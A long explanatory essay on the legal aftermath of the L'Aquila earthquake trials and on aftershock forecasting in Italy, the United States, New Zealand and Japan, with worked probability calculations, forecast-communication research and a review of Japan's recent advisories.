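The Court of Cassation accepted the appeal court's account on 20 November 2015. INGV, the national seismological institute, records that the court rejected every challenge from the prosecution and the families. *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (Physics Today, 2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. The court filed its reasons in March 2016, and Cavallo (2016), in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello*, found their language even more specialized than the appeal court's.

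Much of that language concerns whether one person's words can be the legal cause of another's free decision. Some jurists think they cannot, because no general law describes human choices and only parliament could list the kinds of influence that count. The court disagreed, reasoning that most people behave in recognizable ways in given circumstances, so a judge may start from a generalization about behavior if the evidence about the individual supports it. A court may not convict just because a statement was the sort that tends to mislead, or on one person's story with no general pattern to support it.

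The court also retreated from its ruling after the 1998 Sarno landslides that officials must imagine the most destructive course a disaster could take. It now accepted limits to what they have to foresee. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), Domenico Notaro welcomes the change but doubts that it goes far enough, since the court still treats the mere possibility of harm as enough to create a duty of care. He also thinks criminal law is a poor tool for organizational failures, where many people each do part of a job and none commits a recognizable crime.

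### What the case was about

The defendants convicted at L'Aquila in 2012 were charged with giving the public inexact, incomplete and contradictory information. Much of the world's press reported that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which David Ropeik, a writer on risk, called a mistake in Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict*. Vincenzo Vittorini, who lost his wife and daughter and led the group that pressed for the trial, had said when it began that "nobody here wants to put science in the dock." Ropeik thought the offense was that De Bernardinis communicated badly and that the scientists, who knew how frightened people were, left town without communicating at all. He also blamed the government for convening such a commission without making anyone responsible for talking to the public. But he did not think that poor communication had directly caused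 the deaths.

Ropeik's account fits the final result for De Bernardinis well. It fits less well for the scientists, whom the higher courts cleared precisely because communicating was not their job. (He also overstates their silence, since Barberi had gone on television.)

Maria Brumm took the opposite view in *Why the L'Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication*. The courts were concerned with people who might have slept outside but were persuaded to sleep in their beds. Brumm argued that the swarm had raised the danger only slightly, so sleeping in bed was sensible and people would have made the same choice even with perfect communication. De Bernardinis got the science wrong but still pointed residents toward the right decision for that night. On this view, the defendants were found guilty because the earthquake happened. Brumm acknowledged relying on English press reports, but her argument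 doesn't depend on the details of the trial.

The cost-loss rule partly supports her. Suppose a night in the car costs $20 in discomfort and lost sleep, and a life is still valued at $1 million. About 1 in 200 people died in the worst-hit areas, so going outside was worthwhile only if the chance of the earthquake that night exceeded 0.4%. The two standard models gave daily chances of 0.005% and 0.01%, at least 40 times below that threshold. In a building where one in five would die, the threshold falls to 0.01%, which the higher estimate just reaches. Only the experimental model, which nobody had in 2009, would have justified a night outdoors for the average resident.

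Brumm wrongly assumes that a better message would have made no difference. If the witnesses were right, the victims in the case already had a habit of going outside and needed no forecast to persuade them. They would have kept to it if De Bernardinis had said nothing, and perhaps also if he had said that a strong earthquake was unlikely but possible. No court asked whether the habit was worth the trouble. Even when people spend a cold night in a car out of fear, an official who talks them out of it with a false statement affects what happens to them. Brumm's argument is stronger against the finding that the deaths were foreseeable, which Crispi also considers the weakest part of the judgments.

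The prosecution argued that the scientists were at fault even if they had said nothing false, because they left De Bernardinis's claims uncorrected for five days when the department had promised residents all the information scientists had. Billi accepted this argument. But failing to act is normally a crime only for someone with a legal duty to act, and the appeal court found that the scientists had no such duty. The argument is still a persuasive account of what went wrong, and it explains why residents felt as let down by the scientists as by the official.

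The defense argued that scientists assess the hazard, and officials decide what to tell people and what to do. This is close to the division of labor that Jordan and other seismologists recommend. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that Giulio Selvaggi, who had headed the National Earthquake Center, told the appeal court he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in purple, the color of the highest hazard, and would say the same again. The appeal court accepted the defense's argument, and was right to as a matter of law. In practice, the division works only if the official passes the advice on accurately, and De Bernardinis gave the public his version before he received the advice. An adviser who answers only to officials has no obvious reason to check what the public has heard, which may be why none of the six did.

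### The case against Bertolaso

Bertolaso had planned the reassurance before the experts met, yet he was not among the seven defendants. He stood trial separately for manslaughter over his phone call to Stati and the "media operation" he described in it. Prosecutors had twice asked to drop the case, but at the trial they sought a three-year sentence. The court acquitted him on 30 September 2016 and saw nothing criminal in the call, according to AGI (2016). Stati had already been cleared. Reports differ on the formal ground for Bertolaso's acquittal. AGI reported that he did not commit the act, while Blitz Quotidiano reported that no crime took place.

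De Bernardinis, the deputy who delivered the reassurance on television, is therefore the only person with a criminal conviction for it. This follows from the test for causation. Residents had seen him, and their relatives could testify to that, but nobody in L'Aquila knew about Bertolaso's call until the newspapers printed it.

### The victims' own conduct

The custom of going outside after a shock helped the families in the criminal trials, because it showed that something had persuaded the victims to stay indoors, but it counted against the families in later civil suits.

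In October 2022 Monica Croci, a judge of L'Aquila's civil court, ruled on the collapse of a six-story building in Via Campo di Fossa. The suit concerned the building, not the commission's advice. Croci found the builder and government ministries liable, but cut the compensation by 30% because she held the victims partly to blame. She wrote that staying in and sleeping after two shocks that everyone knew about was "objectively incautious conduct" (quoted in VelvetMag, 2022). L'Indipendente (2022) reports that 24 people died in the building, while Blitz Quotidiano reports 29. The city had been a claimant alongside the families in the criminal trial. After the civil ruling, it asked the families of 27 victims to pay its legal costs, according to L'Indipendente's *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023).

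A second suit dealt more directly with official advice. The families of seven students who died sought damages from the prime minister's office, to which the Civil Protection Department belongs. They lost, and L'Aquila's appeal court upheld the decision in July 2024, so they received nothing. Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA/ "Condotta incauta" dormire in casa* and L'Indipendente (2024) report that the court cleared the office of responsibility and again described the students' conduct as incautious.

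The civil and criminal rulings do not formally contradict each other, since the claims and the defendants differed and a student might never have seen the interview, but they are hard to reconcile. In 2012 Billi found that six people at 6/B Via Campo di Fossa stayed in because officials had reassured them. Ten years later a judge in the same city found that staying in, on the same street and the same night, was careless. Brumm's argument in defense of the experts is a better defense of the residents. If the chance of a destructive earthquake was as low as the standard models suggest, most people who went to bed were not careless by any ordinary standard, and they were running a risk that their own government had told them did not exist.

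### Whether the trial changed how scientists speak

Scientists warned from the beginning that prosecution would silence them. About 4,000 people signed a petition to Italy's president against the indictment. After the appeal, the Edinburgh seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that having to worry about prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion." The American Geophysical Union said scientists need to be able to present their results in good faith without fear of prosecution. KQED's *What Can We Learn from the Italian Earthquake Trial?* called the one remaining conviction a troubling precedent and noted in 2014 that the scientists still faced civil suits. It also reported that Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy analyst, thought the court precedents protecting American weather forecasters would probably cover other scientific forecasts.

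All of this is anecdotal. People with an interest in the verdict were saying what scientists might do, and none of them compared what seismologists told the public before and after the trial.

The judgments give scientists and officials different incentives. Under the appeal ruling, scientists are legally safe if their advice to officials is accurate, and public statements are someone else's job, so they have a reason to say less in public. For officials, reassuring the public can lead to a conviction. One contributor to Amato and colleagues complains that officials are now legally expected to keep people tense enough to go on protecting themselves, which would push officials toward alarm. Lucy Jones, then a science adviser at USGS, thought clearing the scientists was the right criminal outcome, but she did not want her colleagues to feel vindicated. "We need to take responsibility for how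 the information is communicated," she told Physics World.

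## Aftershock forecasts in Italy, the United States and New Zealand

Two weeks after the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government authorized an international commission on short-term earthquake forecasting. Bertolaso appointed its ten members, who were geoscientists from nine countries, and Jordan chaired it. They finished their report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, in May 2011, before the trial court heard its first witness.

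### What the commission advised

The commission found no precursor reliable enough for short-term prediction, and it explained why many look convincing in published studies. Researchers tend to publish their successes, so the studies don't show how often earthquakes occur without the precursor. Few researchers record how the precursor behaves in ordinary times, so nobody can tell how often it appears without an earthquake following.

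Probabilities were therefore the only useful information seismologists could offer, and the commission wanted Italy to publish them all the time, even when they were low. People who had seen the figures in quiet weeks could then compare them with those published during a swarm. Publishing regularly would also help keep amateur predictions from spreading, as they tend to when officials have nothing to report.

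It also recommended that officials set out in advance, in a written protocol, which precautions they would take at which probabilities. Scientists would supply the probabilities, and an independent panel of experts would meet regularly to interpret the forecasts and assess any predictions by amateurs. At L'Aquila, the experts had met at a day's notice, with no figures and no protocol, to support a conclusion that Bertolaso had already reached.

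These arrangements would have made that meeting much harder to misuse. But the panel would report to the head of the Civil Protection Department, and the same department would inform the public. A future head would still control what people heard, as Bertolaso had, unless the forecasts were already public.

California had used fixed thresholds since 1991. Its expert council sorted alerts for a magnitude 7 earthquake on the southern San Andreas fault into four levels by the probability of one within three days. The lowest level ran from 0.1 to 1%, and the highest began at 25%. In nearly twenty years, the council never issued an alert at the highest level, and only two alerts exceeded 5%. The levels gave officials common terms, but offices still used the alerts differently. In March 2009, the council met within hours of the magnitude 4.8 shock near the San Andreas fault, but its advice took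 a full day to reach the state's field offices in southern California, and much of the extra danger had passed by then.

The commission surveyed six countries, including Italy, Japan and the United States. None had regular earthquake forecasts for the whole country, but several forecast aftershocks, and the commission advised Italy to start with aftershock forecasts.

### From a magnitude to a probability

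Aftershocks are easier to forecast than other earthquakes because, as a group, they follow two simple patterns. One of them, the Gutenberg-Richter law, describes their sizes. The number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more is proportional to 10^(−bM). Because b is usually close to 1, that number falls about tenfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

Omori's law states that the rate of aftershocks is proportional to 1/(t + c)^p, where t is the time since the mainshock, c is a short delay before the decline begins, and p is close to 1. Jones and Reasenberg explain in *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California* that the tenth day has about a tenth as many aftershocks as the first. Large aftershocks become rarer only because all aftershocks do, so their average size doesn't fall over time.

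Paul Reasenberg and Lucy Jones combined the two laws in 1989, and USGS has based public forecasts on the result ever since. Reasenberg (1994), in *Computer Programs ASPAR, GSAS and ENAS and APROB*, reprints their paper. The rate of aftershocks of magnitude M or more, after a mainshock of magnitude Mm, is

rate = 10^(a + b(Mm − M)) × (t + c)^(−p)

where a measures how productive the sequence is. From 62 Californian sequences between 1933 and 1987, Reasenberg and Jones took typical values of a = −1.67, b = 0.91, p = 1.08 and c = 0.05, with time in days.

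Take a magnitude 5.0 earthquake, and ask how likely another of 5.0 or more is within a week. Here M equals Mm, so the term with b disappears and the first factor is 10^(−1.67), or 0.0214. (For the same reason, the model gives a magnitude 7 earthquake exactly the same chance of being a foreshock as a magnitude 5.) Adding up the rate over seven days, starting about 15 minutes after the earthquake, gives the expected number of such shocks:

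N = 0.0214 × [0.06^(−0.08) − 7.06^(−0.08)] / 0.08 = 0.0214 × 4.96 = 0.106

An expected number is not yet a probability, since a sequence might contain two such shocks or none. If shocks occur independently of one another at the given rate, the chance of none is e^(−N). The chance of at least one is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−0.106) = 10.1%

For aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more, the expected number is 10^0.91 or about 8.1 times higher, at 0.86, and the probability is 58%.

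Aftershock sequences can differ greatly from the typical one. The value of p was 1.50 after the 1987 Whittier Narrows earthquake and 1.06 after the 1983 Coalinga earthquake. So the aftershock rate fell about 150-fold between the first day and the thirtieth at Whittier Narrows, but only 35-fold at Coalinga.

USGS allows for this by treating a as uncertain. It starts with the range of values from earlier sequences in similar regions, calculates the number of aftershocks for each value, and averages the results according to how likely each value is. As aftershocks arrive, it gives more weight to the values that fit them. It usually doesn't update b, p and c, because fitting several parameters to a single sequence can produce unstable results.

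### The Manhattan Beach earthquake

At 9:30 a.m. on Saturday 28 November 2026, a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck about three miles off Manhattan Beach, on the edge of Los Angeles. It broke windows at the international airport but caused no reported injuries. In *Los Angeles earthquake*, Silverman (2026) reports that the earthquake was the first of that size in the Los Angeles Basin since 2014, and that scientists had recorded more than 100 aftershocks by Sunday.

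*Manhattan Beach Earthquake* (Grace L., 2026) gives the main figures from a USGS forecast. On Saturday the chance of a larger earthquake within a week was about 5%. By 3:30 on Sunday morning it was 3.8%, or about 1 in 26. Jones, now at the California Institute of Technology, told reporters that a larger earthquake follows within three days about 5% of the time.

The worked example gave 10.1%, about twice the first official figure. Timing could explain a small part of the difference, because USGS waits at least 20 minutes before it issues a forecast and the danger falls fastest at the start. But with the 1989 parameters, even a forecast issued an hour after the earthquake would give 9%, so most of the difference must come from the parameters.

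The 1989 paper had given a probability of 4.9%, very close to the figure used today, but only because of a calculation error. The rate formula already counts every shock of magnitude M and above. Reasenberg and Jones summed it over magnitudes a second time, which divided the expected number by about 2.1. The result seemed right because in southern California another earthquake at least as large had followed within a week in 5.6% of cases, and the paper cited this agreement as support for the model. When they corrected the error in 1994, the probability rose to 10.1%, nearly twice the observed frequency.

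Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues (2018), in *Updated California aftershock parameters*, found a likely reason. They fitted the model to Californian sequences since 1980 and got a lower average productivity than the 1989 paper, probably because Reasenberg and Jones had left out sequences with few aftershocks. Halving the productivity, which means lowering a by 0.3, would bring the worked example down to about 5%.

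By Sunday morning, 18 hours after the earthquake, the old parameters and the official forecast were much closer:

| Chance, from Sunday morning | 1989 parameters | USGS forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 5.0, within a week | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Magnitude 4 or more, within a day | 13% | 12% |
| Magnitude 4 or more, within a week | 31% | 33% |
| Magnitude 4 or more, within a month | 43% | 51% |
| Magnitude 4 or more, within a year | 58% | 78% |

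This is partly a coincidence. If the first forecast came within an hour of the earthquake, time alone would have cut its 5% estimate to little more than 2% by Sunday. Jones described the sequence as "a bit more active than average," so the aftershocks probably pushed the official estimate back up. The widening gap over a month and a year suggests that USGS expected the aftershocks to die away more slowly, or to trigger more aftershocks of their own, than the old parameters imply.

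A 3.8% chance of a larger earthquake can also sound more alarming than it is. Larger earthquakes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, so about half of those above magnitude 5.0 would be below 5.3. The chance of a magnitude 6 or larger that week was roughly 1 in 250.

A magnitude 4.0 shock struck the same area on Thursday 3 December, according to FOX 11's *4.0 magnitude earthquake strikes near Manhattan Beach in Southern California* (2026). The forecast had given a 33% chance of at least one such shock that week. At that probability, a single result provides hardly any evidence about the forecast, whether or not a shock occurs.

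Some of the public comment was less careful than the forecast. Edwards (2026), in *Predicted odds For 'the Big One' as earthquakes hit California*, reported the planetary scientist Liliane Burkhard's view that the sequence had not raised the likelihood of the "Big One," the great earthquake that Californians expect on the San Andreas fault. Burkhard noted that the earthquake had happened offshore and away from the main fault. Her view is nearly right as practical advice, since any increase was very small. But clustering models always give some increase, and Page points out in *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities in California* that large earthquakes often begin on secondary faults, as the 1992 Landers earthquake in California and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey did.

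### When aftershocks trigger their own

The Reasenberg-Jones model assumes that the mainshock triggers all the aftershocks. At Manhattan Beach, a magnitude 4.5 shock came about two hours after the first. The model counts it only as another aftershock, but it probably triggered some aftershocks itself.

The ETAS model (for epidemic-type aftershock sequence), which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, lets every earthquake trigger others. The rate at time t is

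rate = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(Mi − M0)) × (t − ti + c)^(−p)

μ is the steady background rate. The sum runs over every earlier earthquake, each with magnitude Mi and time ti. M0 is the smallest magnitude in the catalog, K sets the overall productivity, and α sets how quickly productivity grows with magnitude. Each earthquake starts its own Omori decay, and the forecast adds them together. If α is 0.91, the 4.5 shock would have been about a third as productive as the 5.0.

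The model applies the same rules to foreshocks, mainshocks and aftershocks. Its forecast rises after a big aftershock, whereas under the energy argument that De Bernardinis used at L'Aquila, the danger would fall. The USGS now uses either model, depending on the sequence.

Swarms are harder to forecast. Fluids moving underground or slow slip on a fault may drive a swarm, so it may not fade as Omori's law describes. During a 2016 swarm near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault, forecasters estimated the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the following week. According to Page, their estimates ranged from 0.03% to 1%. They couldn't know how long the swarm would last, since earlier ones in the area had about a 15% chance of ending on any given day. They also disagreed about how often that part of the fault produces very large earthquakes.

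Even for an ordinary sequence, a forecast can depend on how the model represents the earthquake. After a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, forecasters worried about the nearby Garlock fault. In one model, the chance of triggering it was 0.65% when they treated the earthquake as a single point. When they included the length of fault that had broken, the chance rose to between 1.7% and 5.1%, depending on how far south the break extended.

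### What each country publishes

Italy, the United States and New Zealand use broadly similar models, but they differ in who sees the results.

| | Italy | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Civil Protection Department | Public | Public |
| When | Daily, and after moderate shocks | After magnitude 4 or more in the contiguous states | After significant earthquakes |
| Form | Weekly probabilities across a map | Text, table and graphs | Tables, and written scenarios |

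Italy followed much of the commission's advice, but not its advice to publish forecasts. Its system, which Marzocchi, Lombardi and Casarotti described in *The Establishment of an Operational Earthquake Forecasting System in Italy* (2014), combines three clustering models and gives more weight to those that have performed better. It runs every day and again after any shock of magnitude 3.5 or more. As of 2024, according to the review by Mizrahi and colleagues, the forecasts went to the Civil Protection Department and not to the public, so a resident of L'Aquila who wanted to know the probability of an earthquake that week still had to rely on what officials chose to pass on.

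In the United States the system is largely automatic. Initial forecasts appear about 20 minutes after an earthquake, and people can sign up to receive them by email or text message. USGS forecasts the number of aftershocks people may feel and the chances of damaging ones over the next day, week, month and year. It does not publish a map of where aftershocks are most likely, although in 2005 it started an hourly map of the chance of strong shaking in California.

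The wording comes from a template. USGS's *M 4.1* (2024), a forecast for a small earthquake off Los Angeles, opens with advice to drop, cover and hold on. It says that nobody can predict the exact time or place of an earthquake, and that more earthquakes mean a greater chance of a large one. It gives each probability as both odds and a percentage, such as "a 1 in 100 chance (0.7%)" that a larger earthquake would follow within a year. That sentence answers the question residents of L'Aquila had in 2009, without telling them that they are safe or should leave.

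But automated forecasts can mislead readers. According to the summary of the same forecast, there would "likely be smaller aftershocks," with up to one of magnitude 3 or higher. The chance of any aftershock of magnitude 3 or higher, listed further down, was 7%. Someone who read only the summary could overestimate that chance. A notice above the forecast warned that no scientist had reviewed the data.

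New Zealand had to learn about aftershock forecasting during a disaster. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the Canterbury region in September 2010, and a magnitude 6.2 aftershock killed 185 people in Christchurch the following February. GNS Science, the government institute that ran the country's earthquake monitoring service, GeoNet, published tables of expected aftershocks and their probabilities for the region. Its scientists also produced forecasts covering decades, which engineers used when setting standards for the rebuilding. *Seismic Hazard Modeling for the Recovery of Christchurch* (Gerstenberger, McVerry and colleagues, 2014) describes how these longer forecasts combined short-term clustering with slower changes in earthquake activity.

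After the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of November 2016, GeoNet added scenarios to its forecasts. Each described in plain language what might happen next, from a normal decline in aftershocks to a larger earthquake, and gave its probability. Scenarios give people something to picture and plan for, but people may remember a vivid description of a larger earthquake longer than its low probability.

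### How people read a forecast

Forecasters learned early that people could misread even simple statements. Reasenberg recalls that after one Californian forecast gave a 50% chance of a damaging aftershock in the next three weeks, one person took it to mean the next three weeks would be safe and the aftershock might come afterwards. Others asked why the probability of a large aftershock didn't fall once one had happened.

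After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, the USGS therefore also published the number of aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more that it expected each day. Reasenberg and Jones believed that people understood this better because they could see the sequence fading. The change led to fewer awkward questions, but nobody had tested the two versions against each other.

Experiments suggest that the person who expected three safe weeks made an exaggerated form of a common mistake. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, gave scientists and non-scientists forecasts of an eruption within a period of less than a week and asked how likely the eruption was at different points in that period. Participants tended to think it less likely at the beginning than at the end. Changing "in the next" to "within the next" in the forecasts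 did not remove the effect, and the scientists did no better than the non-scientists.

The experiment was about volcanoes, but the mistake would be worse for aftershocks, because the danger is greatest at the start. In the worked example, about 65% of the shocks expected during the week fall on the first day. Someone who hears "10% this week" and waits until the weekend to move a heavy mirror leaves it in place during most of the risk. Forecasters could avoid this by giving a separate figure for the first day, as the USGS table does.

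A map of expected aftershocks can show a low number in two places even though forecasters are much less certain about one of them. In *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps*, Schneider, McDowell and colleagues (2022) tested ways to show this difference in certainty in an online experiment. Participants saw forecasts for the week after an imaginary earthquake. Some saw only the expected numbers, as is usual. Others saw one of three designs that added the uncertainty: a second map beside the first, colors that faded where the forecast was less certain, or a pair of maps showing a low and a high estimate.

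All the designs worked about equally well for places where the forecast was clear. The pair of maps was much better at showing where an unpleasant surprise was possible (places with a low forecast but high uncertainty). This is probably because the high estimate shows the bad outcome directly, whereas with the other designs, readers have to work it out from two pieces of information. The participants answered questions on a screen about an imaginary earthquake, so we can't conclude from the experiment what frightened people would do with the same maps.

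### How the forecasts have performed

The fairest test of a forecast is a prospective one, in which forecasters fix the forecast before the earthquakes happen. In later tests, Italy's experimental forecasts, which began the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, reliably tracked the aftershocks in space and time. The tests could not show whether the system would have been useful the week before the earthquake.

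Italy's official forecasting system faced a harder test in 2016, when a series of destructive earthquakes struck the center of the country over several months. The first large earthquake, near Amatrice in August, was followed by a larger one near Norcia in October, so the sequence did not follow the simple Omori pattern. Marzocchi, Taroni and Falcone (2017), in *Earthquake forecasting during the complex Amatrice-Norcia seismic sequence*, found that the system nevertheless gave reliable forecasts of the larger shocks. Spassiani and colleagues found that it forecast somewhat fewer earthquakes than occurred over a longer period and the whole country.

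In California, the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake also followed a smaller one, of magnitude 6.4, by about a day and a half. USGS issued its first forecast 35 minutes after the 6.4, according to *Aftershock forecasts following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California, earthquakes*. The agency started with the values for hydrothermal areas, which have California's most productive aftershock sequences, and adjusted them as data came in.

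In *Pseudo-prospective Evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS Forecasts During the 2019 Ridgecrest Sequence*, Savran, Werner and colleagues tested a more elaborate model on the same earthquakes, with and without a map of California's known faults. They ran it after the sequence but gave it only the data available at the time of each forecast. Both versions captured the general course of the sequence but forecast somewhat too many earthquakes, too often for chance to explain. Including the faults helped little because few of the aftershocks fell on them. A sequence that reached a major fault might give a different result, but such sequences are rare.

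Aftershock forecasts tend to be least reliable in the first day after an earthquake, when the danger is greatest and people most want information. Reasenberg and Jones compared their forecasts with daily aftershock counts after the Northridge earthquake. A model fitted to the first 24 hours greatly overestimated the number of aftershocks in the following days, while models fitted to two days or more did well. In the first hours, seismic networks also miss many small shocks because so many arrive at once.

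These tests don't establish how well the models forecast very large earthquakes, because most of the evidence comes from small and moderate shocks, which are common enough to count. Forecasters use the Gutenberg-Richter law to extrapolate to larger earthquakes, and the spread of estimates for Bombay Beach shows how much a forecast can depend on that extrapolation.

### Are small probabilities any use?

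The commission's strongest critics, Peresan, Kossobokov and Panza (2012), objected in *Operational earthquake forecast/prediction* that it promoted short-term probabilities without evidence that they were useful, and gave too little weight to alarm-based methods, some of which they use themselves. In these methods, an algorithm looks for unusual patterns in past earthquakes and declares an alarm for a region over months or years. Researchers can then count how many large earthquakes fell inside the alarms and measure how much area and time the alarms covered.

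They had reason to question the forecasts' usefulness, since even a perfectly calibrated forecast may not change what anyone does. The commission itself admitted that nobody had convincingly shown what short-term forecasts add to long-term hazard maps.

A more serious problem for residents is that their alternative is imprecise. In 1996, Russian scientists used a version of one such method, M8, to mark out a square 660 kilometers on each side around part of Kamchatka. They expected an earthquake of at least magnitude 7.5 there between 1993 and 1998. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck near the middle of the square 20 months after they sent their warning. The prediction succeeded on the method's own terms, and the authorities used it to train soldiers. But the square was larger than Italy, and the alarm had a year or more left to run when the warning was sent, so nobody could use it to decide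 whether to sleep at home on a particular night. The commission thought that such methods might prove better than long-term forecasts, but that their error rates and large areas made them unsuitable for operational predictions.

Other critics thought the public did not need short-term forecasts at all. Wang and Rogers (2014) titled their paper *Earthquake Preparedness Should Not Fluctuate on a Daily or Weekly Basis*. An earthquake can strike in a week when the forecast is low, and it will do the most damage where buildings are weak. People who watch the daily figure may prepare when it rises and relax when it falls, although the bookcase by the bed is equally dangerous in both cases.

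Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014) replied in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting Can Enhance Earthquake Preparedness* that short-term information can add to permanent precautions without replacing them. The commission had already called building codes and the strengthening of old buildings the most effective measures. Silence is also hard to maintain during a swarm, because people ask what is going to happen. At L'Aquila, they got their answers from Giuliani and De Bernardinis.

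Whether small probabilities would alarm people is harder to settle. The commission expected regular publication to make people calmer and better informed, citing social science research and experience in other countries. It had no measurements from Italy, where the public had never received such forecasts. In 1994, after about five years of public forecasts in California, Reasenberg described problems that mostly involved confusion, but he was not looking for anxiety.

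The objection that the probabilities are too small to use is weakest for damaged buildings, whose owners have to decide when to let people back in after a large earthquake. Each week they wait reduces the risk. With the 1989 parameters, the chance of an aftershock no more than one magnitude unit smaller than the mainshock is 58% in the first week and 5% in a week that begins 15 days after the mainshock. Businesses and residents used USGS forecasts to decide when to return to some damaged buildings after the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994.

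## Japan's week-long advisories after large earthquakes

On 9 March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan. Two days later, the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake and its tsunami killed more than 22,000 people, according to *After a 7.7 magnitude quake, Japan warns of slightly higher risk* (Yamaguchi, 2026). A leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office gives another case from 1963, when a magnitude 8.5 earthquake struck off the island of Etorofu about 18 hours after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. Few large earthquakes lead to a larger one, but after 2011 the government decided to tell people on the coast about the possibility.

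### A rule based on magnitude

Japan has two advisory systems. One covers the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off the southwestern coast, and has existed in its present form since 2019. The other began in December 2022 and covers the trenches off Hokkaido and Sanriku, the northeastern coast of the main island. An earthquake of moment magnitude 7.0 or larger in or around a zone officials mapped in advance usually triggers an advisory in either system. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) then announces that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or larger is more likely than usual, and the government asks people to take special care for a week.

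Japan ties precautions to an earthquake's magnitude and location, rather than to probabilities as the international commission had advised Italy to do. Seismologists can establish both within a few hours without a forecasting model. The probabilities Japan publishes come from counting what happened after past earthquakes around the world. The Cabinet Office's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報とは* gives those for Hokkaido-Sanriku, and its review of the first Nankai advisory, *南海トラフ地震臨時情報(巨大地震注意)発表を受けての防災対応に関する検証と改善方策* (2024), gives those for Nankai.

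| | Larger earthquake within a week | Chance | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido-Sanriku advisory (after 7.0 or more) | 19 of 1,529 cases | About 1% | About 0.1% |
| Nankai advisory (after 7.0 or more) | 6 of 1,437 cases | About 0.4% | About 0.1% |
| Nankai warning (after 8.0 or more) | 7 of 103 cases | About 7% | About 0.1% |

The first two counts cover similar numbers of earthquakes worldwide, so the threefold difference between them probably comes mostly from how officials defined a larger earthquake. For Hokkaido-Sanriku, they used a broad definition that included any earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more within 500 kilometers.

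The base rates come from long-term forecasts. Officials put the chance of a great Nankai earthquake at 70 to 80% over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 1,000 in an average week. For Hokkaido-Sanriku they used only the most likely magnitude 8 earthquake, off Nemuro in eastern Hokkaido, which they put at about 90% over 30 years. Other parts of those trenches can also produce great earthquakes, so the base rate for the whole zone must be higher, and the official tenfold increase is therefore somewhat overstated.

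A week is a reasonable length for the advisory. Of the 19 larger earthquakes that came in the first week, 16 came within three days. Another eight came between the end of that week and the thirtieth day. The daily chance of a larger earthquake is about 25 times the official base rate for the first three days, three or four times the base rate for the rest of the week, and less than twice the base rate for the rest of the month.

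During the week, officials ask people to carry on with work and school, but to be ready to leave at once and to check their supplies, furniture, evacuation route and how they would contact their family. Ishinomaki City, on the northeastern coast, suggests turning up the volume on phones, sleeping in clothes suitable for an escape, keeping an emergency bag within reach and staying out of rooms near a cliff. It tells travelers they don't need to cancel trips to the area.

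Only the Nankai warning involves evacuating beforehand, and only from places where a tsunami would arrive very quickly. The cost-loss rule partly supports this. Using the earlier figures of $20 a day per evacuee and $1 million per life, a week's evacuation at a probability of 7% is worthwhile if more than 0.2% of the evacuees would die in a tsunami if they stayed. At a probability of 1% the share must exceed 1.4%, and at 0.4% it must exceed 3.5%. Some low-lying districts might exceed even those shares. But most people on the coast would have time to reach high ground after the shaking, so being ready to run gives them much of the benefit of evacuation at almost no cost.

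### Three advisories and no great earthquake

JMA has used the two systems three times.

| | Nankai, August 2024 | Hokkaido-Sanriku, December 2025 | Hokkaido-Sanriku, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First earthquake | 7.1, 8 August, 16:42 | 7.5, 8 December, 23:15 | 7.7, 20 April, 16:52 |
| Moment magnitude | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Advisory issued | 19:15 | 02:00 the next day | 19:30 |
| Great earthquake within a week | No | No | No |

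In December 2025 a fairly large earthquake did follow, with a magnitude of 6.9, off Aomori on the Friday of the advisory week, as Virgin Radio Dubai's *Tsunami advisory lifted after earthquake hits Japan's northeast* reports. But an earthquake of magnitude 7.8, the smallest that would have counted, releases more than 20 times as much energy. In the week after the April 2026 advisory, the largest shock had a magnitude of only 5.6. By the end of August, JMA had issued no further advisory for Hokkaido-Sanriku.

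No great earthquake struck during the three week-long advisories, as expected from the official figures. If the chances were 0.4%, 1.2% and 1.2%, this would happen 97% of the time. The record therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the probabilities are right.

### How people responded

The August 2024 advisory came just before the Bon holiday, one of Japan's busiest travel periods. Hotels in at least six prefectures had more cancellations than usual, shoppers hoarded supplies, and some railways slowed or suspended trains, according to Jiji Press' *南海トラフ情報、発信検証へ 政府「過剰反応招いた」* (2024). Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had urged people to go ahead with their holidays, but he had also called off a foreign trip at the last minute, which some officials thought had contributed to the reaction. The city of Tokushima still held its Awa Odori dance festival, which draws more than a million people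 over five days, after taking extra safety measures, according to the Cabinet Office's *南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う防災対応事例* (2025).

Most people heard about the advisory, but few prepared. *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題* (Yasumoto, 2026) reports a survey of 9,400 people that began the day after the advisory was issued. About 81% had heard of it. Among those in the designated area who had heard of it, 21% checked their food and water and 9% checked that their furniture was secure.

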